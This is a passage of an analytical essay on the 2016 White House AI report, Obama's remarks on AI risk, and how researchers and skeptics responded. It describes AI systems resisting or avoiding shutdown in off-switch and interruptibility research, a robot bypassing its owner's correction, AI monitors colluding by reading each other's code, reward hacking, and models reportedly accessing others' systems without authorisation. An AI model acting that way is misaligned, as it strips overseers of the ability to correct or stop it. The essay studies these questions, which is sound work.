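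Many of Obama's worries about the present were economic. He worried that AI might eliminate jobs, suppress wages and increase inequality. Jezebel's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life* quotes him saying that "most people aren't spending a lot of time right now worrying about singularity."

### Hostile people before runaway machines

Dadich then asked about people like Musk and Bostrom, who feared that AI might outpace our ability to understand it. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre Bostrom directed, reproduced this exchange. The exchange was more direct than page 8 of the report, which names neither man.

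Obama began with what he called "the more immediate concern." If a computer can play Go, he said, an algorithm that maximises profits on the New York Stock Exchange is probably within sight, and the first person or organisation to have one could bring down the market. He said somebody might also tell an algorithm to penetrate the nuclear codes and launch missiles. If that was its only job, and it was self-teaching and effective, "then you've got problems."

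Obama told his national security team not to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world" and to worry about hostile governments and groups that might use AI to break into systems. He thought defending against them was conceptually much like existing cybersecurity work, except that the defenders would have to get better because the attackers would.

Obama's order of priorities matches the report's, but his "as much yet" is milder than the Committee's "little impact." Officials could follow his directive and still assign a few people to study the long-term danger, and "yet" implies that the advice was temporary.

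The directive also separates hostile people from dangerous machines, but events have not always fit that distinction. When Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, no enemy had sent them and they weren't taking over the world. A security team that looked only for hostile actors could have missed this kind of accident, even though the Committee had asked for work on accidents as part of safety.

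Ito generally agreed with Obama, but said a few people saw "a fairly high-percentage chance" of general AI within ten years. He doubted this himself because he thought it would take "a dozen or two different breakthroughs," and he suggested monitoring when these might happen.

Suppose there are twelve breakthroughs, each with an 80 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and that none depends on another. The chance that all twelve arrive in time is

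0.8¹² ≈ 7%,

and with 24 breakthroughs it falls to about 0.5 percent. So someone can be optimistic about every separate problem and still think early success unlikely. The weak point is the assumption that the breakthroughs are independent, since one discovery, such as the transformer, may lead to several others or make them unnecessary.

The ten years ended in August 2026, apparently without General AI. That is some evidence against the people Ito mentioned, but it can't prove them wrong, because they predicted only a high chance.

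Obama's remark about benchmarks shows that he also favoured monitoring. He had later generations in mind, while the Committee wanted regular reports to current officials.

Obama went further on international agreements than the White House report does on page 8. When Dadich asked about a new kind of arms race, Obama said that norms, protocols and "verification mechanisms" for cybersecurity, and for AI in particular, were in their infancy. He thought the United States, which other countries saw as the leading cyberpower, should offer to restrain itself if they did the same. He expected this to be hard, because the line between offence and defence is blurred and because Russia, China and Iran don't always share American values. His argument was about cyberattacks, but a working verification system would also help governments that later wanted to limit more dangerous AI.

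### The power cord

Obama answered Ito's caveat with a joke. He said, "You just have to have somebody close to the power cord," and when you see general AI about to happen, "you gotta yank that electricity out of the wall, man."

The mathematician Alan Turing had raised the same idea in a 1951 radio talk, imagining people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments." Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quoted Turing in *The Off-Switch Game* and asked how hard this would be. Some people had argued that a machine has no reason to resist being turned off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself, but the usual reply is that almost any goal gives it a reason. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off, so it is more likely to succeed if it keeps people away from the switch.

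A robot can also learn to avoid interruptions without any such reasoning. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, gave the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside are then worth

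½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owners wanted it to prefer the outdoor work and only meant to keep it dry.

Laurent Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong had co-written the review of AI predictions that the subcommittee cited. MIRI (2016) announced their paper in June, two months before Obama's conversation. Their remedy was to have the robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already does this, because it rates each action by the best thing the robot could do next, even if a person then forces it to do something else. Another method, Sarsa, uses what the robot actually does next, so interruptions distort its estimates, but a simple change fixes this.

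Orseau and Armstrong also proved that even an ideal learner, too powerful for any real computer to run, could be made safe to interrupt. They offered this as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. But the proofs describe the agent's behavior in the long run, after unlimited opportunity to explore, and they assume that its designers have given it the right reward.

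Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose paper came out in November, did not assume that the robot knows exactly what people want. Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner, who knows which. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the owner decide:

- Acting at once is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
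- Letting the owner decide is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, because a rational owner will stop the action only if it is harmful.

The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, unless it is certain of the action's value and thinks its owner makes mistakes. Suppose it is sure that the action is worth 2 and expects the owner to stop it wrongly one time in ten. Asking is then worth only 1.8, so the robot does better by bypassing the owner. With the same error rate, the uncertain robot would still ask, since asking would be worth 4.2.

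A machine should not always defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. Designers would have to make the machine unsure enough to accept correction but sure enough to be useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this a "fine balance." Nobody in 2016 knew how to build it into a very capable system.

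The joke also assumes that there is one cord and that somebody will see the danger in time. Unplugging one computer does little if copies of the program are running elsewhere, and the report's milestones were too vague to show when to pull the cord. By September 2026, two members of Congress from opposite parties had introduced a serious version of the idea, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown if a system posed a risk of catastrophic harm (OK! Magazine, *Barack Obama Bashes Donald Trump and His Administration*, 2026). This legal authority would be useful, but a shutdown order works only if people can still carry it out.

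### Musk's account of his meeting with Obama

In April 2023, Musk wrote on Twitter that he had tried for years to warn the public about AI. He said he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president "not to promote Tesla or SpaceX, but to encourage AI regulation," according to the Daily Wire. Mollman (2023) reported the same post in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’*.

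This is Musk's own account, given more than six years after the event, and he did not say in the post when they met or how Obama replied. It is plausible, since Fortune (2024) reported that Musk visited the White House several times under Obama and Trump, but those visits don't confirm what the two men discussed. If they met as he described, Musk did not get what he wanted. In the *Wired* conversation, Obama favoured a "relatively light touch" from government while a technology was young.

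### Whether Obama's view changed

In a November 2023 interview with The Verge, Obama still focused mainly on jobs and public debate. Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs* reports that he wondered what would happen to young lawyers if ChatGPT could write better research memos than them. He thought AI might need "cross-border frameworks and standards and norms," and he hoped governments would teach people that it is "a tool, not a buddy."

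By September 2026 he sounded more worried. He told donors at a private fundraiser that the technology's rapid development by companies "can be dangerous" without stronger oversight, according to The News International's *Obama urges democrats to build AI plan before it’s too late* (2026). The article cites a New York Times report based on a partial transcript from his office.

He explained his view more fully on 18 September at Colgate University in New York State. InternetUA's *Компанії самі це не вирішать* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says he thought AI was entering a phase of recursive self-improvement, with models doing a growing share of their own training. In 2016 the subcommittee had treated this as speculative. Obama also accepted that nobody could completely rule out a superintelligence escaping human control, but he was more worried about two other dangers.

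The first risk was that a system with no evil intent might carry out its instructions in a catastrophic way. An AI told to maximise investment profits, for example, might cause a blackout if it calculated that this would increase them. The second risk was that people might misuse AI, for example to make new strains of smallpox or attack critical infrastructure.

The investment example shows the change most clearly because Obama had used a similar one in 2016. He worried then about who would own a program that was very good at making money on the stock exchange. Ten years later, he worried about what the program itself might do to make money, even if its owner meant no harm. AI-risk researchers had long shared this later concern, and Baum had imagined a harmful stock-market superintelligence in the same month that *Wired* published the conversation.

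Obama's views on policy changed even more. At Colgate he compared AI to aviation, medicines and food, and Business Today's *'Market forces can't guarantee AI safety'* quotes him as saying "Government has to be regulating this." He rejected the argument that market forces and lawsuits would make companies careful enough. He also thought AI could help cure cancer without companies releasing autonomous agents onto the internet, and that they were releasing them because they needed products to justify their valuations. Mint's *The AI clash* reports that he expected serious federal regulation to be "at least a couple of years" away and saw voluntary restraint by companies as the best available substitute until then.

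Some of the new emphasis was political. Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) places his remarks in the run-up to the midterm elections, and he was criticising a president who opposed regulation. But he also talked about recursive self-improvement and misaligned goals, which a campaign about jobs and corporate power did not require. He still ranked runaway superintelligence below other dangers, as he had in 2016, and still called AI a machine and a tool, but he no longer said that general AI was a reasonably long way off.

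## How AI-risk researchers read the report

In 2016, AI-risk researchers told Obama's science office, OSTP, that a machine might carry out its instructions in a catastrophic way. Obama repeated this warning in 2026. The researchers were replying to OSTP's Request for Information of June 2016, which limited replies to 2,000 words. OSTP (2016) published the replies on 6 September, five weeks before the report came out.

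The replies in OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) are a strange mixture. One person's entire answer was "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and another asked whether officials had seen *Terminator*. The subcommittee wrote on page 8 that fears of superintelligence had long been a subject of science fiction, which was a fair description of some of the replies. But others came from people who worked on the problem professionally, and several of them tried hard to distance themselves from science fiction films.

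MIRI wrote that researchers were worried about machines pursuing their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals weren't quite what people wanted, rather than about machines becoming conscious and rebelling. MIRI compared the problem to writing a tax code, where it is hard to design incentives that reliably produce good results even though the people following them have some common sense and goodwill. The "dystopian vision" on page 8 of the report describes machines that might escape human control without explaining why anyone expects them to.

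The Committee also attributed the fears to "some influential industry leaders," although it had Bostrom's reply, which named six prominent AI experts who shared them, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading textbook, and Hassabis of DeepMind.

### What the researchers asked for

Bostrom, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted the government to fund technical safety research and the subcommittee to consult groups that already studied the future of AI. He listed four "shovel ready" research topics: scalable oversight, interruptibility, reward hacking and value learning. Amodei and colleagues had described scalable oversight and reward hacking in their paper on the cleaning robot, and Orseau and Armstrong illustrated the problem of interruptibility with a warehouse robot. Value learning means working out what people want without asking them, even though they are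 not perfectly rational.

This is harder than it sounds, because a program has to infer both what a person wants and what he mistakenly believes. Suppose a man walks to a café that closed last month. A program that assumes he knew about the closure will conclude that he wanted to go to a closed café.

Andrew Critch of MIRI called for universities to teach AI researchers a "security mindset," which means searching creatively for ways a system might fail before trusting it. Computer security teams spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. Critch thought machine learning researchers had less of this habit because in their field it is often quicker to build something and see what happens.

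Critch also gave OSTP a reason to doubt the capacity claim three months before the Committee made it. He agreed that studying the cleaning robot's problems would help with harder versions of them later, but warned that other serious control problems "will not be apparent in near-term technologies."

His example came from game theory. Suppose two programs each choose whether to cooperate or betray. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Betrayal scores higher whatever the other program does, so standard theory predicts that both will betray. But suppose each program can read the other's code, and cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Critch showed in his own work that such programs can both cooperate without exchanging a message.

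This could be a serious problem if people rely on one AI system to monitor another. Nobody would have discovered it by studying self-driving cars or sentencing software in 2016. It was still a theoretical result about idealised programs, and Critch couldn't say how many problems of this kind there were.

Other researchers asked for public funding, including Goodfellow in OpenAI's reply. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, made the most specific request. He recommended that at least 5 percent of AI funding go to making systems robust, understandable, safe and aligned with human values. Five percent of the federal total for 2016, about $1.2 billion, would have been $60 million.

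The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price mainly asked for serious attention to superintelligence. In the excerpt that MIRI published, he recalled an estimate by the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. Good took a figure of £100 billion for the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the economy, and suggested that an "ultraintelligent machine" might be worth a million times as much. But Good added that "the sign is uncertain," meaning the machine could instead cause an enormous loss. Price's point applies even if the effects are probably good, because effects that large deserve study.

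The table compares the main requests with the Committee's response.

| Request | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Research on scalable oversight and reward hacking | Bostrom | Mentioned, as two of the cleaning robot's five problems |
| Research on interruptibility | Bostrom | Absent from that list of problems |
| Research on value learning | Bostrom, Goodfellow | Absent from the same list, though the companion research plan includes it |
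| Public money for long-term safety research | Bostrom, Goodfellow | Adopted in principle on page 8, with no amount |
| At least 5 percent of AI funding for safety | Mallah | Absent |
| Training in a security mindset | Critch | Mentioned in a weaker form, as advice to list bad outcomes and test for each |
| Contact with groups that study the future of AI | Bostrom | Mentioned: the subcommittee cited their forecasting research |
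| Serious attention to the long-term question | Price | Adopted in part, as "some attention" |
| No broad regulation | Bostrom, MIRI | Adopted |

### Did they want different policies?

Bostrom told OSTP that regulating AI because of long-term concerns would be "extremely premature and undesirable," since current systems were nowhere near powerful enough to threaten society and might not be for decades. MIRI also advised against broad regulation, citing the uncertainty about AI's future and the good that AI research could do in the meantime.

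The people most convinced that the fears were justified, including Bostrom and his colleagues, asked mainly for research money and expert advice. A government that thought the fears baseless could have granted most of this. Their requests are probably the best evidence from 2016 for the Committee's conclusion that policy should be nearly the same either way.

Critch warned that alarming the public would make scientists defensive and lead them to dismiss the problem, so he wanted experts to think it through first. A researcher with that strategy has reason to ask a government for less than it should do if it is convinced of the risk.

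Critch, Mallah and MIRI also wanted developers to cooperate, because they worried that competitors would cut corners on safety. This request depended much more on fears about long-term risk than the researchers' other requests did. Critch argued that a misaligned superintelligence would do far more harm than any company or country would suffer by coming second. None of the report's 23 recommendations deals with such a race. The researchers didn't all agree about it either. OpenAI warned in its reply that countries that overtook the United States in AI would be able to "out-smart us," which is an argument for racing.

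Some people did want regulation. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan imagined a social media company in 2032 whose AI is told to maximise profit. The AI finds that profits are 0.6 percent higher when one party holds the presidency, and it quietly changes what voters in five swing states see. Toyama wanted licences and government oversight for riskier systems, and records of some systems' decisions, like an aeroplane's black box. Such rules would also help with ordinary accidents and manipulation, but Toyama wanted them because the potential risk was so high. The Committee proposed nothing comparable for AI in general.

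### Why MIRI welcomed the report

MIRI called the report "very promising." Its post quoted the whole passage from pages 7 and 8, including the sentence that superintelligence should have little impact on current policy, and called the recommendations about AGI "reasonable." The Future of Life Institute reposted MIRI's November newsletter, which called it "a major development" that Obama and the White House report were discussing the intelligence explosion, Bostrom's book and open problems in AI safety.

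MIRI welcomed the report even though it put aside a danger that MIRI considered grave. MIRI didn't explain its reaction at length, but its post gives some clues. It first praised officials for acknowledging the discussion about AI risk at all. Two years earlier, Brundage had complained that many people were misdescribing Bostrom's argument. Now a federal committee had described an intelligence explosion without ridicule and had accepted that prudence required some attention to it.

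MIRI also noted that the report discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and cited Armstrong and colleagues' review of AI predictions, which MIRI counted as one of its own papers. Such citations can help a small field attract students and grants.

Early in its post, MIRI quoted the Committee's recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and their challenges. This was close to what MIRI had requested, though the Committee promised MIRI nothing. Even a little money would have helped MIRI a lot. The same November newsletter reported that MIRI was $160,000 short of its fundraising goal and needed to close the gap within a month to go ahead with its plans for 2017. Federal spending on AI research was about 7,500 times that shortfall.

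MIRI quoted the same-policies claim in a long extract but did not discuss it, so its approval doesn't show that it accepted the claim. A person can find it reasonable to fund research and watch for milestones and still think that a government that took the danger seriously would do much more. Critch's warning about hidden control problems is hard to reconcile with the Committee's view that addressing present risks is the best preparation for later ones. MIRI apparently saw the report as a beginning, since it hoped for "a much more in-depth and sustained conversation".

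The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* mentions the institute's reply to OSTP and Obama's discussion of Bostrom in *Wired*, but not the report. The institute's work in Britain had more visible results. One of its researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt, gave evidence to a parliamentary committee, which in October recommended a standing commission on AI. According to the institute, the British government announced in January 2017 that it intended to create one.

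The review also describes plans for more research on scenarios in which AI arrives "unexpectedly soon." The institute did not necessarily expect this, since Bostrom had told OSTP that dangerous systems might be decades away. The Committee held a similar view of the timing, but used the likely late date as a reason to give the subject little weight, whereas the institute thought an early arrival was worth preparing for.

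### Hibbard's dissent

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin-Madison was much less pleased. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, an essay dated 27 November, Hibbard (2016) opened with a quiz on whether people should compare the promise of AI to the hookah, to advances in mobile computing, or to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He thought the last answer was right. According to Hibbard, the report instead repeats a comparison with mobile computing that it attributes to "many." He suspected that OSTP's staff also knew the right answer and chose the milder comparison to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence.

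He started from the close links between mental behaviour and physical brain function. If minds have a physical basis, he reasoned, technology will inevitably produce brains as good as ours and then better ones. He expected AI to put many people out of work in the near term and eventually to do every job better and more cheaply than people, though he did not expect anything like *The Terminator*. He also expected people to adopt talking machines as constant companions, which would give the machines great power to manipulate them, especially children who had learned to talk from machines.

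Hibbard's most original worry was about inequality. Human brains all have roughly the same intelligence, but he thought artificial ones would vary as much as buildings and ships do. Rich people could buy bigger artificial brains, use them to become richer and then buy bigger ones still. A few minds would end up far ahead, speaking languages that ordinary people couldn't understand, which would exclude those people from the most important policy discussions. This could happen without anyone losing control of a machine, and an AI system that obeyed its owner perfectly would make it worse.

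Hibbard thought OSTP's recommendations were weak because it had underestimated AI. OSTP wanted open data standards and transparency about how AI systems make decisions when state and local governments use them with federal money. But Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems, including private ones. He had called for democratic control of AI since his book *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002).

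Hibbard answered two objections to openness about how AI works. The first was that it would teach criminals to build harmful systems. He accepted that this was a valid concern, but replied that respectable companies also hide wrongdoing in secret software, as Volkswagen had done to cheat emissions tests. He proposed that the government search for powerful AI systems as it already searches for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second objection was that openness would put companies and armies at a disadvantage against their rivals. He thought the government should defend the public's right to know anyway.

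The first step of Hibbard's argument is weaker than he made it sound. If brains are physical, building a better one is possible in principle, but we can't infer from this when it will happen. A member of the Committee could have agreed with him about the distant future and still defended a modest policy for the next ten years.

His proposals are more useful as a test of the same-policies claim. Volkswagen's fraud involved no advanced AI, so a right to inspect important software makes sense even if superintelligence never arrives. But a national effort to find hidden AI systems would be hard to justify unless such systems might be very dangerous.

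Hibbard had explained how such a search could work in a reply to OSTP in the summer of 2016. Powerful systems might be detectable through their use of energy, computer chips and network bandwidth, and through their need to interact with the world to learn. The method would work much less well for finding a stolen copy of a finished system, since running a system usually takes far less computing power than training it.

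### Two answers from 2017

Two documents from the following year take positions on the same questions as the Committee. Neither replies to the report or names it, so they are evidence of what AI-risk researchers thought about AI, but not of how they read the report.

The first came out of a workshop held in San Francisco in August 2017 by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with powerful future technologies. The 22 participants included researchers from MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, Oxford and Cambridge, as well as Tom Kalil, a former deputy director of OSTP under Obama. Duettmann (2017), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, reported that their estimates for AGI ranged from 0 to 80 years. The zero came partly from people who thought that civilisation already counts as a superintelligence. Participants gave considerable weight to dates more than 25 years away, but many also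 gave significant weight to earlier ones, which is hard to reconcile with the White House report's view that AGI was "very unlikely" within 20 years.

Like the Committee, the participants distrusted forecasts. They drew a different conclusion, which was that safety work should be useful whether AGI comes early or late, and that any extra effort should lean towards the early case. An invented example shows why. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AGI comes early and an 80 percent chance that it comes late. One project is worth 100 if AGI comes early and nothing otherwise, and a second is worth 100 only if it comes late. The second looks four times as valuable. But if AGI comes late, other people will have decades to do the same work. If there is a 90 percent chance that they would do it anyway, starting now adds only

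80% × 10% × 100 = 8,

compared with 20 for the first project. So a late date can be the most likely one without being the one to prepare for first. Duettmann wrote that researchers "should not take later arrival scenarios as reason for complacency."

The workshop's advice to governments was otherwise close to the Committee's. It recommended investigating near-term threats such as poor cybersecurity, encouraging international cooperation and giving more money to AI safety organisations. Duettmann also strengthened one part of the capacity claim, arguing that secure computers are a precondition for safe AGI as well as a present need. Even if researchers gave a machine the right goals, hackers could reprogram it or a bug could distort its behaviour.

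The Committee had put research first. Some workshop participants thought instead that much of the technical safety work would have to wait until people knew what kind of system they were dealing with. They saw the urgent task as arranging cooperation between developers, so that everyone could slow down when the time came.

The participants also doubted that milestones in single fields would give much warning, because an early AGI might do worse than specialised programs on any particular test and then learn quickly. One suggestion was to measure how much AI shortens the time to the next scientific breakthrough, which would have been a better signal than a housecleaning robot.

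Another difficulty with the Committee's same-policies claim was that nobody had settled which policy would be right if the fears were justified. The workshop's participants took the fears seriously but could not agree on whether to speed AGI up or delay it. One argument for speed was that computers will be more powerful later, so a late AGI might improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene. One argument for delay was that many separate AI services could do the same work more safely while researchers solved the safety problem.

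The second document is the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 statements that the Future of Life Institute published after a conference in California in January 2017. Hassabis and Musk signed it. One principle is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Another is to plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, which is how bad an outcome would be multiplied by how likely it is. Under that rule, a 1 percent chance of a disaster deserves 20 times as much effort as a 50 percent chance of a harm one-thousandth as bad. The Committee had called the long-term risks "speculative" and the present ones "less extreme," but it never weighed probability against severity in this way. The principle doesn't include a probability, though, so a signatory who thought superintelligence almost impossible could still have accepted the Committee's priorities.

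Prunkl and Whittlestone, who worked at Oxford and Cambridge, named the report when they criticized the label "long-term" in 2020. The Committee used the label loosely, and so did Bostrom, whose reply to OSTP had used the phrase "long-term concerns" for the dangers of very advanced AI.

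## How skeptics of superintelligence read the report

Many of the people who advised the White House in 2016 thought superintelligence deserved less attention than Bostrom and MIRI wanted. Some considered it remote or impossible. Others feared that alarmed officials would write bad regulations, or that the subject was distracting from harm AI was already doing. Most of them wrote before the report came out, so their replies show what the Committee heard rather than what they thought of its conclusions. Oren Etzioni and Alan Bundy commented on the report itself.

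### Superintelligence as remote or impossible

Stephen Smith replied to OSTP for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading AI society. In the extract MIRI published, he wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligent AI as Bostrom's book presents it. He thought that successes on narrow problems, such as AlphaGo's, had misled people into believing machines already had general intelligence. He also said that the prominent people who repeated Bostrom's warnings came from outside AI. This was only partly true, since the AI researchers Russell and Hassabis shared the concern.

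Smith still took safety seriously. He asked for a funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering," nearly the same phrase that appears in the report's Recommendation 19. He also wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep up. But he thought losing control of an AI system was "no different from" losing control of any other autonomous system. AI-risk researchers would disagree, because an advanced AI system, unlike a faulty autopilot, might act to prevent people from correcting it.

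The officers of the AI group at the Association for Computing Machinery, the world's largest computing society, told OSTP that superintelligence was decades away "and might never be realized." The Committee's forecast of "at least decades" was close to theirs. The officers thought that exaggerated hopes and fears both do damage. People who overrate AI may use it carelessly, and their disappointment can lead to a backlash against research. The officers wanted the government to consult AI researchers and their professional societies before making decisions.

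Tim Day of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a weaker argument, that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become sentient and acquire a will of their own. MIRI had explicitly rejected that idea in its own reply, and a program can cheat on a test without being conscious.

### Fear of bad regulation

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a libertarian advocacy group, worried more about the government than about AI. Hagemann (2016), in *Public Interest Comment*, advised officials to avoid discussing "hyperbolic hypothetical doomsday scenarios" and to intervene only when harm became a realistic prospect. He thought such speculation would invite reckless regulation and discourage private investment. He quoted Felten's May 2016 remark that AI was confined to narrow tasks as an encouraging sign that the White House understood this.

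Much of Hagemann's case depends on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can quantify, and uncertainty, which they can't. Since nobody had quantified the danger of a runaway AI, he thought officials should treat such scenarios with "dismissive skepticism." But a probability nobody can calculate isn't necessarily zero. He was also less strict about benefits, counting "much greater benefits" still on the horizon while excluding equally unproven harms.

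Other policy groups made similar recommendations. In *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Castro and New (2016) warned against "unfounded alarmist narratives." Thierer and Castillo (2016) argued for "permissionless innovation," the principle that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models without asking first.

In his reply to OSTP, William Rinehart of the American Action Forum, another policy group, proposed that before making a new rule, regulators should document actual harm to consumers, explain why existing law can't deal with it, and show that the rule's benefits outweigh its costs. This test is reasonable for a shopping app, but for a disaster from which people could not recover, it would allow new rules only when it was too late for them to help. Rinehart did accept that designers might specify the wrong objective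 and that an AI system might then meet it in a way they didn't intend, a problem known as reward hacking.

Graham Gilmer of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton complained that "hysteria" about killer robots might derail research and distract from more legitimate ethical concerns. Yet he also suggested that the government set up approval mechanisms for AI research, modelled on those for experiments on people, which would have burdened researchers more than anything Bostrom requested.

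Hagemann's fear had little basis in what AI-risk researchers were asking for in 2016, since Bostrom and MIRI also opposed broad regulation. It looks more reasonable in hindsight, because by 2026 people with worries similar to the researchers' were calling for joint American and Chinese control of AI chips. The Committee followed his advice against proposing broad regulation of AI, but went against his advice by describing a doomsday scenario.

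### Superintelligence as a distraction

Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, objected to the topic for a different reason in her June 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She called worry about the singularity "hand-wringing" and a "distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today." She argued that developers were building sexism, racism and other discrimination into machine-learning systems, which might already be worsening inequality at work, at home and in the courts. Warnings from Musk and Bostrom had meanwhile attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences.

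Her article reached the White House through at least one reply to the Request for Information. Miriam Young of DataKind, a non-profit that provides charities with volunteer data scientists, quoted it to OSTP and asked the government to support a more diverse group of future AI experts.

Crawford argues that the present harms of AI matter more than superintelligence, and that worrying about superintelligence draws attention away from them. The first claim is easy to support, because biased software was already affecting people in 2016 and superintelligence was not. The second requires evidence that people would otherwise have spent the time or money on present harms. A donor who pays for research on superintelligence wouldn't necessarily have paid for a study of sentencing software instead.

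In the White House report, at least, superintelligence crowded out very little, since fairness and jobs get much more space than it does. Crawford's supporters could still object to the reasoning on page 8, where the Committee presented work on present risks as the best preparation for speculative ones. People who lose a job because of a biased program deserve the government's attention whether or not helping them teaches officials anything about superintelligence.

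### Etzioni's poll of AI researchers

Two publications from September 2016 gave skeptics some academic support. One was the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, in which a panel of experts considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat to humankind."

The other was an article in *MIT Technology Review* by Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI had sent his one-question poll to 193 of its Fellows, researchers whom it honours for long and significant contributions. The poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field," and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows replied, or 41 percent:

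| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the poll had not asked about threats. Russell had answered the poll with "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted among people who weren't worried. Müller and Bostrom did ask the most-cited AI authors about consequences, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

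Dafoe and Russell also denied that Bostrom's argument depended on superintelligence arriving soon. Bostrom thought the dates in his survey were, if anything, too early. Climate change may do its worst damage decades from now, but few people think this is a reason to ignore it. Dafoe and Russell warned against confident pessimism by citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is memorable but selective, like the subcommittee's list of failed forecasts.

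The rebuttal is right about what the poll can show. The format also hides much of the Fellows' uncertainty, because each could choose only one answer. A Fellow who saw a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 60 percent chance of it later would choose "more than 25 years." If all 80 Fellows had thought this, the poll would have shown no support for an earlier date. So the poll shows that few Fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years, but not that they considered it very unlikely.

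Smith wrote to OSTP on AAAI's behalf that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligent AI, but three-quarters of the AAAI Fellows who answered Etzioni thought it would arrive eventually. Smith may have meant only that most researchers doubted Bostrom's account of it.

Etzioni responded on 2 November, three weeks after the White House report came out. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said the White House report had "allayed to some extent" his concern about this. He evidently valued the report's calm tone. Hagemann had wanted officials to avoid the subject, but their sober description of it may have reassured some skeptics more than silence would have.

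### Bundy's "wisely ignores"

In a review dated two weeks later, Bundy recommended the report as balanced and said it brought "a note of sanity" to an over-excited debate. He wrote that the report "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity."

This is not literally true, because the Committee gave reasons for setting those concerns aside. He went on to summarise them: the Singularity is far off if it happens at all, and the right immediate actions are the same either way. "Ignores" is a fair description of the 23 recommendations, none of which mentions superintelligence, but on page 8 the Committee accepted that prudence calls for "some attention" to it.

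Bundy's summary is also firmer than the original. He dropped the "almost" from the Committee's statement that the policies should be "almost exactly the same," and he left out the plan to watch for signs of General AI. MIRI had welcomed the same passage. Both sides could find support in it because it includes the danger in policy without specifying how much weight it should get.

Bundy praised the report's brief treatment of the Singularity but thought other subjects, mostly present-day problems, deserved more. He objected that the report offers no way to get machine-learning programs to provide the explanations doctors need before they can take responsibility for a diagnosis, and that it does not cover the personal data that Facebook and Google collect. He also expected AI to destroy jobs faster than society could adjust, perhaps causing a period of mass unemployment.

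### Felten on runaway growth

Felten, who had co-chaired the subcommittee, set out his own views on an intelligence explosion in four blog posts in January 2018, a year after the Obama administration ended. The posts go well beyond the doubts in footnote 15, and they are not evidence of what the other members believed.

The posts respond to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

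In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten first argued against a literal singularity. In mathematics, a quantity reaches a singularity when its growth rate becomes infinite. Exponential growth never does this, because its doubling time stays the same. Money at 1 percent interest, for example, always takes about 70 years to double. For a literal singularity, the doubling time has to shrink towards zero. If machine intelligence took ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on, it would double infinitely many times within 20 years. Felten knew of no theoretical basis for expecting this, and he thought that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially.

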